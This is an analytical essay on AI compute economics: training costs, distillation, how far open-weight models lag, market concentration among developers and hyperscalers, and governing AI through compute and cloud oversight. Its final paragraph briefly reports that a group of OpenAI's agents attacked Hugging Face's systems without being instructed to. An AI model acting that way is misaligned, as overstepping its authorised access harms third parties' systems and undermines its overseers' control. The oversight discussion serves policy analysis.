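Followers can read what others have published, as Wu did with DeepMind's papers, but leading companies now publish less. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the design, data and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Its rivals had to rely on leaks or on staff who changed employers, or find the same methods themselves. DeepSeek and the ScaleRL team, by contrast, explained their reinforcement learning methods in detail.

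A follower that knows what works can also skip experiments, which take up most of a leading company's research compute. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs. MiniMax's share fits this reasoning, at more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was only slightly higher than OpenAI's. Even MiniMax spent more than three times as much on other research compute as on final runs, so learning from the leaders did not let it skip most of the research.

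Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, save a follower the cost of pretraining. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and paid only for the additional training. But a follower can start only from models that others choose to release.

In distillation, a follower sends a stronger model many tasks, collects its answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. This can be much cheaper than reinforcement learning, because the follower's model learns from every token of a copied solution and does not first have to find the solution by trial and error. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, an older language model, with 3% of the training compute, though someone had already paid to train BERT.

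Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale. According to Denain and Wu, it counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, more than by DeepSeek or Moonshot. At an illustrative 2,000 tokens per exchange and $15 per million tokens, MiniMax's exchanges would have cost about $390,000, compared with the $141 million it spent on research compute in a year. Exchanges ten times as long would still have cost only about $3.9 million.

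It is much harder to tell how much distillation helped. The accusation comes from a competitor, and MiniMax's high share of spending on final runs has other possible explanations. Denain and Wu also mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but they give this little weight because the model could have learned to do so from Claude-written text on the web.

### Wider access and better performance

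Pilz and colleagues describe the effects of falling costs with a simple model:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer invests in training compute. The function f_h converts that money into a number of operations, which depends on the price and speed of chips, and f_a converts the operations into the model's performance, p. Both functions improve over time, so a given level of performance takes less investment each year, which the researchers call the access effect. A given investment also buys better performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

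Suppose chips and methods together become ten times as efficient each year, and a certain ability costs $400 million to reach today. Three developers spend $500 million, $50 million and $5 million a year. The table shows what it would cost today to match what each budget buys in each year.

| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching the ability | $400 million | $40 million | $4 million |
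| Value of the leader's $500 million | $500 million | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Value of the follower's $50 million | $50 million | $500 million | $5 billion |
| Value of the small laboratory's $5 million | $5 million | $50 million | $500 million |

The leader can reach the ability now, the follower within a year and the small laboratory within two. By the time the follower gets there, however, the leader can train a model that would cost $5 billion today. The follower always stays the same distance behind:

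Lag in years = log(leader's spending ÷ follower's spending) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

If the leader spends ten times as much as the follower and the yearly gain is tenfold, the follower lags by one year. If the leader increases its spending 3.5 times over the first year, in line with the current trend, and the follower's spending stays flat, the difference becomes 35-fold and the lag grows to about 19 months.

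The example assumes that everyone benefits equally from better methods, which is probably wrong. Leaders keep some discoveries secret, and some methods work best in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer language model designs at different amounts of compute. For small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20. An extrapolation to 10²³ FLOP puts the reduction at more than 20,000. Most of that comes from the switch to the Transformer, which is the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and training data. The extrapolation goes five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, but if it is even roughly right, a small laboratory gains far less from new methods than a large company does.

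Open weights also help followers by letting them use systems they did not train, a possibility the model leaves out. Performance can also reach a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget no longer gives a noticeable advantage. Pilz and colleagues expect followers to catch up in such areas, though a leader may keep its customers if it has built its AI into products they already use.

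### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best proprietary one in early December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The leading proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

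The lag grows every day until the next open-weight release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Among the earlier models Raschka lists, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. By these figures, the lag has not narrowed steadily since 2024.

Other measures mostly give a somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capability index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks the models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its result is close to Epoch AI's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that lag for the best open-weight model in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models small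 enough to run on a consumer GPU trailed the frontier by up to a year.

How far an open model appears to lag the frontier can depend heavily on the test. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* averages four benchmarks and concludes that Llama 3.1 405B had only caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had released 16 months earlier. By Raschka's index, the same Llama model was 71 days behind the frontier.

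The lag is also shorter than differences in spending would suggest. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about 15 times as much as MiniMax's over the following year. With a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, the formula above would put a company with MiniMax's budget 14 months behind. The actual lag may be shorter partly because the makers of the best open-weight models spend more than MiniMax did, but distillation and published methods probably also shorten it. Developers may also tune their models to do well on benchmarks, in which case the true lag is longer than the scores suggest.

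### What a lead of a few months is worth

New abilities lose their price premium quickly. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a given score falls by 66% in the first quarter after a model first reaches it, compared with 32% a quarter two years later. An answer that initially costs $1 would cost about 34 cents after three months and 12 cents after six. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability only until competitors match it. At these rates, most of the premium is gone by the time open-weight models arrive, so leading companies also lose it to each other and to their own cheaper models.

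A three-month lead can still be enough for a developer with many customers to recover the cost of a very expensive final training run. In May 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at over $47 billion a year, or almost $12 billion a quarter, which is 24 times the estimated cost of training Grok 4. Only part of that revenue depends on having a better model than the open-weight developers, and Anthropic also has to pay for running its models and for its research.

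The value of the lead depends on the task. Mozilla's figures suggest that open-weight and proprietary models are both good enough for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. The newsletter Interconnects observes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model, and that the best proprietary models keep making more valuable tasks possible. But once an open-weight model can do a task, the cost of that task drops sharply. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) therefore expects open-weight models to gain ground in repetitive work. It also expects proprietary developers to pull ahead where they can train directly on user feedback.

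Open-weight models are not always the cheaper choice either. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that they threaten the leaders less than they seem to, because proprietary models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of ability. GPT-5.6 Luna, a proprietary model, cut the cost of a GPQA answer 725-fold.

Public releases can also understate a leader's advantage. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after that, the real lead was six months. Pilz and colleagues add that a model good enough to speed up research on chips and training methods could help its owner extend the lead.

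## Who can afford the largest runs, and what that does to competition

In 2023, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure, less than the estimated $490 million cost of training Grok 4. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, Anthropic would spend the cost of training Grok 4 in less than five days.

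### Budgets, revenue and losses

OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, but its revenue covers less than half of its costs. Revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). The operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026), so operating costs for the quarter were about $21 billion. OpenAI expects to use up another $40 billion of cash in 2027 (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026). Most of that money has to come from investors and lenders.

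Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to the $5.0 billion it spent on expensive short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme. Spending on compute was about 59% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. According to Nolan, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. That would pay for more than three years of compute at the third-quarter rate.

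Both companies plan to spend far more. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI gave investors a compute target of $600 billion in February and had raised it to $856 billion by July. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Rijo notes that the payments stretch over about two decades. At its current rate of spending, Anthropic would need 22 years to make them, so the contracts make sense only if its revenue keeps growing.

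### What the hyperscalers spend

The hyperscalers build most of the data centres that these developers rent. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows their capital spending rising from $97 billion in 2020 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. At the 2026 rate, they spend the cost of Grok 4's run every five and a half hours. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), some of this money goes into leases and power contracts for future data centres, so not all of it buys compute that is usable now.

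Analysts repeatedly underestimated the total for 2026. Their average forecast rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

The hyperscalers' operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment, has grown more slowly than their capital spending. Epoch AI fitted growth curves to the quarterly accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital spending grew about 70% a year, while operating cash flow grew about 23%. If those trends continue, spending will overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, give or take a quarter or so depending on where the fit begins. Amazon's free cash flow, which is what remains after capital spending, had already fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion over the year to March.

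All five companies are still profitable, because the cost of a data centre counts against profits gradually over its useful life. But they increasingly need outside money to build more. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds, according to The Decoder.

### One run as a share of a yearly budget

A simple way to judge whether a developer can afford a large run is to divide the run's cost by the developer's annual spending on compute. The table uses Grok 4's estimated cost of $490 million.

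| Developer | Yearly compute spending | Cost of the run as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $50 billion (planned for 2026) | 1.0% |
| Anthropic | $40 billion (third quarter of 2026, annualised) | 1.2% |
| Reflection | $1.8 billion (rental contract with SpaceX) | 27% |
| Z.ai | $216 million (research only, to June 2025) | 227% |
| MiniMax | $141 million (research only, to September 2025) | 348% |

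The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic include the chips used to answer users' questions. If half of Anthropic's compute goes into research, as it did at OpenAI in 2025, the run takes up 2.5% of its research compute. The figures for the two Chinese companies are more than a year old, and their budgets have probably grown since.

Grok 4 is also a dated benchmark, since xAI released it in July 2025. If the cost of the largest runs had continued to grow by a factor of 3.5 a year since then, such a run would cost about $2.9 billion by December 2026. Anthropic could still afford that, at 7% of its annualised spending, but it would equal more than a year and a half of Reflection's rent.

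A developer also has to pay for the experiments that lead to a run. If total research compute costs ten times as much as the final run, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, a programme that ends in a $490 million run costs $4.9 billion. Anthropic spends that much on compute in about six weeks, while MiniMax would take 35 years to spend it at its 2025 rate. The cost of the full programme therefore keeps out companies such as Reflection that could pay for the run alone.

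### Owners, users and makers of leading models

How concentrated AI compute looks depends on whether one counts the companies that own the chips, the developers that use them, or the developers with the best models.

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Meta roughly a tenth, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none, yet both were among the largest users. The next table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute the five largest known developers used in December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. The last column compares each estimate with a world total of 16 million.

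| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range | Share among the five | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28.4% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| All five | 6.13 | | 100% | 38% |

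The world total is uncertain too, because chips take time to install. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then. If chips entered use three months after sale, 16 million were in operation; if they took six months, 12 million were. Epoch AI concludes that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers, to systems that choose posts and advertisements, and to AI for images, biology and robotics, among other uses.

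Developers rank differently when judged by their models. In May 2026, Epoch AI called OpenAI and Anthropic the two leaders in language models and judged DeepMind to be behind them in coding agents, although DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic. In early December, an Anthropic model led Raschka's index, and the best open-weight model came from Moonshot, which is not among the five developers in the table.

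### Two values of the same index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squared market shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, which gives large companies more weight. A monopoly has an index of 100² = 10,000, and a market with a hundred equal companies has an index of 100. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

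If the five developers are the whole market, their shares give:

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200

If the market is all 16 million H100-equivalents, the same five developers contribute much less:

10.9² + 9.9² + 7.4² + 6.2² + 3.8² ≈ 325

How much the other users add to the second result depends on their size. If each were as large as SpaceXAI, 16 of them would account for all the remaining compute and raise the index to about 560. With many small users, it would stay close to 325. Using the lower world total of 12 million would raise the five developers' contribution to about 580.

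Most of the first result, 2,200, comes from the choice to count only five companies. The index for five companies cannot be below 2,000, its value when all five are equal, so we can learn little from it about the developers' sizes. Errors in the estimates matter less. With DeepMind at the top of its range and the others at their central estimates, the index is about 2,450.

The right market to measure depends on the question. For someone renting chips, the market includes all GPUs, since one that ranks advertisements could also train a language model. No single developer uses enough of that supply to set the price alone. But buyers who want access to the most capable model have only a few sellers to choose from, and chips used to rank advertisements don't give them any more options. Neither index measures the market for AI models, since a developer can use a lot of compute and sell little.

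About 9.9 million H100-equivalents were in use outside the five developers, enough for 49 fleets the size of the one that trained Grok 4. But many companies own these chips, most are busy, and a training run needs many chips with fast connections between them.

Ownership of compute is more concentrated than its use. Google owns a quarter of the world's compute, which adds 25² = 625 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, almost twice what the five developers together add when compute is counted by user. Renting spreads that compute among more users, but it can also increase concentration. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 moved about 300,000 H100-equivalents of compute from SpaceXAI to Anthropic, a larger developer. If nothing else had changed since December 2025, the index among the five would have risen by about 140 points. The deal was a rental contract, but a merger with that effect in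 a highly concentrated market would be presumed unlawful under the American merger guidelines.

### The argument for an oligopoly

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each can affect the price. The argument that the cost of compute leads to one has four premises:

1. Larger training runs produce better models.
2. Only a few companies can pay for the largest runs.
3. Companies with older or weaker models cannot earn enough to catch up.
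4. The large companies that own the chips favour their own laboratories and partners.

If all four premises are true, fewer developers can build each new generation of models, and those that remain can eventually raise their prices. The budgets above support the second premise, at least for a whole research programme, but the other three are weaker.

### Whether more compute makes better models

Extra compute usually improves a model if everything else stays the same, but companies differ in much besides compute. At the end of 2025, Anthropic used about a third less compute than OpenAI. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026, compared with over $40 billion for OpenAI in August. Revenue is an imperfect measure of quality, but it shows that customers did not simply go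 to the developer with the most chips.

Meta is a clearer counterexample. Its laboratory used about five sixths as much compute as Anthropic by the central estimates, though the ranges overlap enough that it may have used more. Yet in May 2026 Meta was still spending heavily to catch up. A company can buy chips faster than it can develop training methods or gain experience with them.

A developer's total computing power may also matter more than the size of any single run. Epoch AI calculates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at once. Such a developer can test many more ideas before it commits to a final run, which helps even if that run is no larger than a competitor's. The first premise is therefore stronger if it says that larger research budgets produce better models over time, though Meta's results suggest that a large budget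 is not enough by itself.

### Chinese developers with less compute

Chinese developers are a better test of the argument, because they have had smaller budgets and restricted access to Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI thinks the five American developers probably have more computing power than any others in the world. If so, no Chinese developer had more than SpaceXAI's roughly 0.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

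The gap in spending is larger for the companies that publish accounts. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost 23 times as much as Z.ai's in the year to June 2025 and 35 times as much as MiniMax's in the year to September. Neither Z.ai nor MiniMax represents the whole Chinese industry, since a large company such as Alibaba can use its own cloud business.

A developer could use Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's, but would need many more of them. Epoch AI estimates that one Cambricon Siyuan 590 is equivalent to 0.26 H100s, so matching the 200,000 GPUs used for Grok 4 would take about 770,000 of them. They would need more connections between them and would probably use more electricity for the same work.

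Revenue limits how quickly these companies can close the gap. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. The two American companies were earning revenue at a rate of $105 billion a year in August 2026. If the 10% applies to that figure, the six Chinese firms were earning about $10.5 billion a year, or $1.75 billion each on average. A $490 million run would take 28% of an average firm's annual revenue, before any spending on experiments, salaries or chips to serve customers.

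The best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best proprietary one in early December. Some companies spend 20 or more times as much on research as others, but their models are not years ahead, partly because followers can learn from the leaders.

The shortage of chips may hurt Chinese developers more when they sell their models than when they train them. Every answer takes compute, so a company with few chips can serve few users at once. Releasing a model's weights gets around this problem because other companies can then run the model on their own chips, but the developer earns little or nothing from much of that use. A Chinese model can therefore hold down American developers' prices without earning its own developer enough to match American budgets.

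### What universities can still train

Universities are much further from the frontier than the Chinese companies. A research group with $1 million for compute could buy 365,000 H100-hours at the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 an hour, enough to run 42 GPUs for a year. Grok 4's run would have cost 674 times as much at the same price.

Some important experiments still cost less than a million dollars. KataGo's first run cost $31,000, and the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero cost $294,000. A university group could afford to repeat work on that scale if it started from a model that someone else had released, but not to train DeepSeek's base model, which cost about $6 million.

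The ScaleRL study cost over $800,000. A university group with a $1 million budget could perhaps have run it once, with little money left to correct mistakes, but could not have checked whether the fitted curves still hold for a run a hundred times as large.

Researchers can pool their resources, as BigScience did for BLOOM, and the Allen Institute for AI publishes its models with details of how it trained them. But both work far below the scale of the largest companies. Academics and smaller competitors depend on what developers choose to disclose about reinforcement learning at the scale of Grok 4. When universities do less research, smaller competitors also lose a source of free methods.

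### Competition on price

Even when there are only a few sellers, they can compete hard, and the leading developers did so in 2026. The Straits Times credits OpenAI's recovery partly to "aggressive price cuts". Nolan notes that Anthropic reported losing about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters to lower prices on new models and contract discounts. That is 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue. Its sales still rose by $5.4 billion because customers used the models much more.

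At the end of September, Anthropic's existing customers were also spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier (a net revenue retention of about 900%), even though cheaper models were available. This suggests that a follower with an older model will struggle to win these customers on price alone. However, some of them may have sent part of their new work to cheaper models as well, which Anthropic's figures would not show.

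Low prices do not prove that the market will stay competitive. OpenAI cut its prices while its costs were twice its revenue. A developer without investors willing to cover such losses could not match those prices for long. If weaker competitors drop out or sell themselves, as Cursor did, the remaining companies could raise prices later. Open-weight models would limit any increase, since anyone with enough chips can keep offering a model that its developer has already released.

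The third premise is therefore more accurate about a developer's income than about its survival. Six Chinese firms operate on a tenth of the two leaders' revenue, some with support from a profitable cloud or advertising business. They can keep releasing models a few months after the leaders but cannot easily pay for a programme at the leaders' scale.

### Suppliers that are also competitors

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors about its dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are also its customers. According to Forlini, Anthropic states that the three companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its plans from the compute it orders.

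The owners' behaviour so far gives the fourth premise little support. Google and SpaceX both rent large amounts of compute to competing developers, and they earn too much from it to turn those rivals away. That could change if an owner decided that a better model was worth more than the rent.

The shortage of compute is a more immediate problem for smaller developers, and it would hurt them even without favouritism. Axios reported in April 2026 that the hyperscalers were not adding compute fast enough to meet demand, despite expected capital spending of nearly $700 billion that year. Chip-hour prices had risen about 30% by May, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. When the two largest customers sign contracts for several gigawatts, other buyers have to compete for the remaining capacity and pay more for it.

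Anthropic is also trying to depend less on its suppliers. Through its Anthropic Direct programme, it leases dedicated infrastructure from partners that provide the sites, power and buildings. The rent totals $125.2 billion over the five-year leases, excluding interest. A developer with Reflection's budget of $1.8 billion a year has no such alternative if its provider raises prices or ends a contract.

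### The fall in AI shares as a test of financing

OpenAI needs investors to keep supplying money to cover its losses, and the hyperscalers need them to fund their building plans. In August 2026, Epoch AI thought financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. But in early November, AI shares fell sharply, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 had its worst day since March 2020.

Azhar (2026), in *Madness and mayhem*, sees a "flight to quality, not a collapse". Spending on AI kept rising, and he puts AI revenue at $345 billion a year, 4.2 times its level a year earlier. He expects the hyperscalers to do best and considers the smaller specialised clouds the most vulnerable. His newsletter advises investors, and he made this early judgement only days after the fall.

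OpenAI was still raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion the following week, although it had put off selling shares to the public until 2027. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its share sale. Both companies evidently expected to find investors after the fall, but their plans are weaker evidence of investor demand than completed sales would be.

The hyperscalers must eventually recover their spending. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data centre, the owner needs about 20% of the construction cost each year to recover its investment with a normal return. If all of the $777 billion for 2026 went into such data centres, they would have to bring in about $155 billion a year, plus running costs. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute budgets total about $90 billion a year, and much of that pays for data centres from earlier years. The hyperscalers therefore need a great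 deal of income from other customers and their own products, or much larger payments from the two developers.

If money became scarce, competition could weaken or strengthen. Smaller clouds would fail first, and developers would lose suppliers that do not compete with them. Profitable companies such as Google could continue to build. But unsold servers would push rents down, as they began to do in November, and make runs cheaper for developers that trail the leaders. Developers such as Reflection, which have long contracts at earlier prices, would benefit least.

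If money remains available, OpenAI and Anthropic will probably use a growing share of the world's compute. Epoch AI illustrates this with a simple calculation. Suppose the two companies start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute each year, while the total triples:

Share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

Their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five years. With 40% each, they would contribute 3,200 points to the world index, up from about 200 at the start.

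The supply of chips may not grow fast enough for that. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Once the two companies use most of the world's compute, they can keep quadrupling theirs only if the whole industry's compute also quadruples. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending would then have to more than double each year, even with better chips. In the forecasts that Vanguard collected, the hyperscalers' spending rises to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and stays near that level until 2030. If those forecasts are right, the two companies would have to get much of their growth by outbidding other users of chips, including the smaller developers that compete with them.

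## Whether costly runs make AI easier to govern

If only a few companies can pay for the largest training runs, governments have only those few to watch. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute could help governments see who is developing powerful systems, influence who gets chips, and enforce rules. Five of the paper's 19 authors worked at OpenAI, so it partly reflects the industry's view.

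In their view, rules for finished systems would not be enough. A trained model runs on far less hardware than it took to train, so nobody can find every copy, and thieves can steal one. A dangerous model could also do harm inside the company that built it, before any customer uses it.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing AI through computing power on four properties: governments can detect large amounts of it, owners can withhold it, anyone with access can measure it, and few companies supply it.

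Large runs are easy to detect because they use a lot of electricity. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. At that rate, the 200,000 GPUs behind Grok 4 drew about 255 megawatts. The 512 GPUs that DeepSeek used for R1 would have drawn about 0.65 megawatts, which would be hard to notice in a commercial data centre, and KataGo's first run needed at most 28 GPUs. Monitoring electricity use would therefore detect the largest runs but miss some cheaper ones that also produced important results.

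An observer who finds a data centre cannot tell from the building who is using its chips or what for. Musk's company, for example, built Colossus 1 for its own Grok models but now rents it to Anthropic. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that data centre owners would have to report how customers use the chips.

Chips are easier to withhold than ideas, because their owner can disconnect a user, while anyone can copy a published method. Google kept its first TPUs to itself, but Facebook, volunteers and David Wu used DeepMind's papers to rebuild the method behind its Go programs. Withholding chips from a whole country has been less effective. American export rules have left Chinese developers with less compute, yet their best open-weight model is only about three months behind the frontier. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that such rules encourage smuggling, the use of foreign cloud services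 and the development of a separate chip industry.

Compute is easy to count for someone with access to the records, but much harder for outsiders. The first estimate for AlphaGo Zero was three or four times too high, and the cost of AlphaStar depends on whether "TPU" means one chip or four. A cloud provider avoids these problems because it bills customers by the chip-hour. Converting chip-hours into FLOP still requires knowing the utilisation rate, which Denain and Wu estimate at 1% to 20% for reinforcement learning.

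Chip-hours put an upper limit on the computation in a training run, even when the chips' utilisation is unknown. Grok 4's estimated 246 million H100-hours could have produced at most 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or twice that in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the model used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The supply of advanced chips was highly concentrated when Sastry and colleagues wrote. TSMC had about 90% of the market for making other companies' most advanced chips in 2020, and ASML was the only maker of the machines needed to print them. Nvidia designed over 90% of data-centre GPUs. Chip design has become somewhat less concentrated since then, as Google now sells TPUs directly. But TSMC makes those too, so a government with influence over TSMC can still affect their supply. Such a government has much less influence over the chips that Huawei and Cambricon design for the Chinese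 market.

Rules for AI chips could leave almost all other computing unaffected. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was a high-end AI chip for data centres.

### Cloud providers as a checkpoint

Most developers rent at least some of their chips, so a government could ask the cloud providers for information. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compare this to the way banks check their customers for money laundering. They propose four jobs for providers:

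- protecting models and data from theft
- keeping records of which customers use large amounts of compute
- checking that customers are who they say they are and that their reports are accurate
- restricting access for customers who break the rules

Providers already have billing records and basic technical data about how customers use their hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute the training has used. These records and data do not show what the customer trained the model on or whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities. To check these things, a provider would need access to the customer's code and data, or new technology that lets customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

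Reinforcement learning makes even this harder, because chips do much the same work when a model generates rollouts as when it answers users' questions. At its peak, Reflection's run used 82% of its GPUs for generation. A provider that sorted workloads into training and ordinary use might recognise only the other 18% as training. Counting all of a customer's chip-hours would avoid this error, but a company with many users could then look as if it were training a very large model.

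### When the provider is not independent

Oversight through compute providers works best when the provider has no stake in the outcome, but AI developers often have close ties to the companies that own their hardware.

| System | Owner of the hardware | Owner's relationship to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Google | Same corporate group |
| OpenAI Five | Google | Cloud provider, from the same group as the rival laboratory DeepMind |
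| GPT-4 | Microsoft | Investor and exclusive cloud provider |
| Grok 4 | xAI | The developer itself |

No outside company could check AlphaGo Zero or Grok 4. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply when a company supplies compute to itself, so that it cannot escape them by calling the use internal. The company would then be legally required to report, but it would still be reporting on itself.

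An investor that also rents out the chips is a separate company from the developer, but it loses money if it stops a run. If Microsoft stopped one of OpenAI's runs, it could lose rent and part of the value of its shares. Even a provider without shares in the developer can depend on it for revenue. SpaceX would lose about a third of its revenue if it cut Anthropic off. Sastry and colleagues say that cloud companies have "flawed incentives" because they profit from granting access. They would prefer that regulators decide who may use the chips and that providers only carry out those decisions.

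A compute provider that competes with its customer may have a reason to report minor problems as serious ones. SpaceX and Google, for example, both rent compute to Anthropic while developing their own models. If they had to examine Anthropic's runs closely, they could also learn trade secrets. A duty to report only the customer's identity and chip-hours would reveal less, though a competitor could still tell from the chip-hours how much Anthropic is investing.

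Governments could check the owner's report against chip makers' sales records and electricity companies' data on how much power a site draws. Sales records would have shown that xAI had enough GPUs for a run as large as Grok 4's, but not whether it carried one out.

Inspectors could also work inside the developer. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. They could do this regardless of who owns the data centre, and they could see training data and test results that a cloud provider cannot. But a company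 that chooses its evaluators voluntarily can also replace them. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

### Few developers to inspect, but powerful ones

Permanent teams of evaluators are practical only if there are few developers. Five teams could cover the five large American developers, which together used an estimated 38% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A few companies can also agree on common safety standards more easily than hundreds can, and can more easily notice when one of them breaks the agreement.

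However, the same companies have more influence over the rules than a dispersed industry would. They have the technical knowledge that regulators need and a lot of money at stake. Sastry and colleagues warn that powerful companies may try to use government control over compute to their own advantage.

Safety rules can also protect large companies by accident. If a team of evaluators cost a developer $10 million a year, that would be 0.025% of Anthropic's annual compute spending at its third-quarter rate, but 7% of MiniMax's research compute budget for the year to September 2025. Exempting smaller runs would reduce this problem, and Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale compute out of the rules.

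Government control of compute carries its own risks. Sastry and colleagues discuss a proposal, which they call speculative, that would let AI chips start a very large run only if several parties approved it. This would prevent one reckless company from acting alone, but it would also give each of those parties a veto over new technology. An authoritarian government could use similar controls to suppress its opponents. Sastry and colleagues therefore want any such controls to include legal safeguards and regular reviews.

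### The calls to slow down and antitrust law

In September 2026, the leading developers tested how far a small group can coordinate. Amodei called for slower progress because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems without instructions to do so. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. His plan began with embedded evaluators, followed by an agreement among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and then coordination with authoritarian governments.

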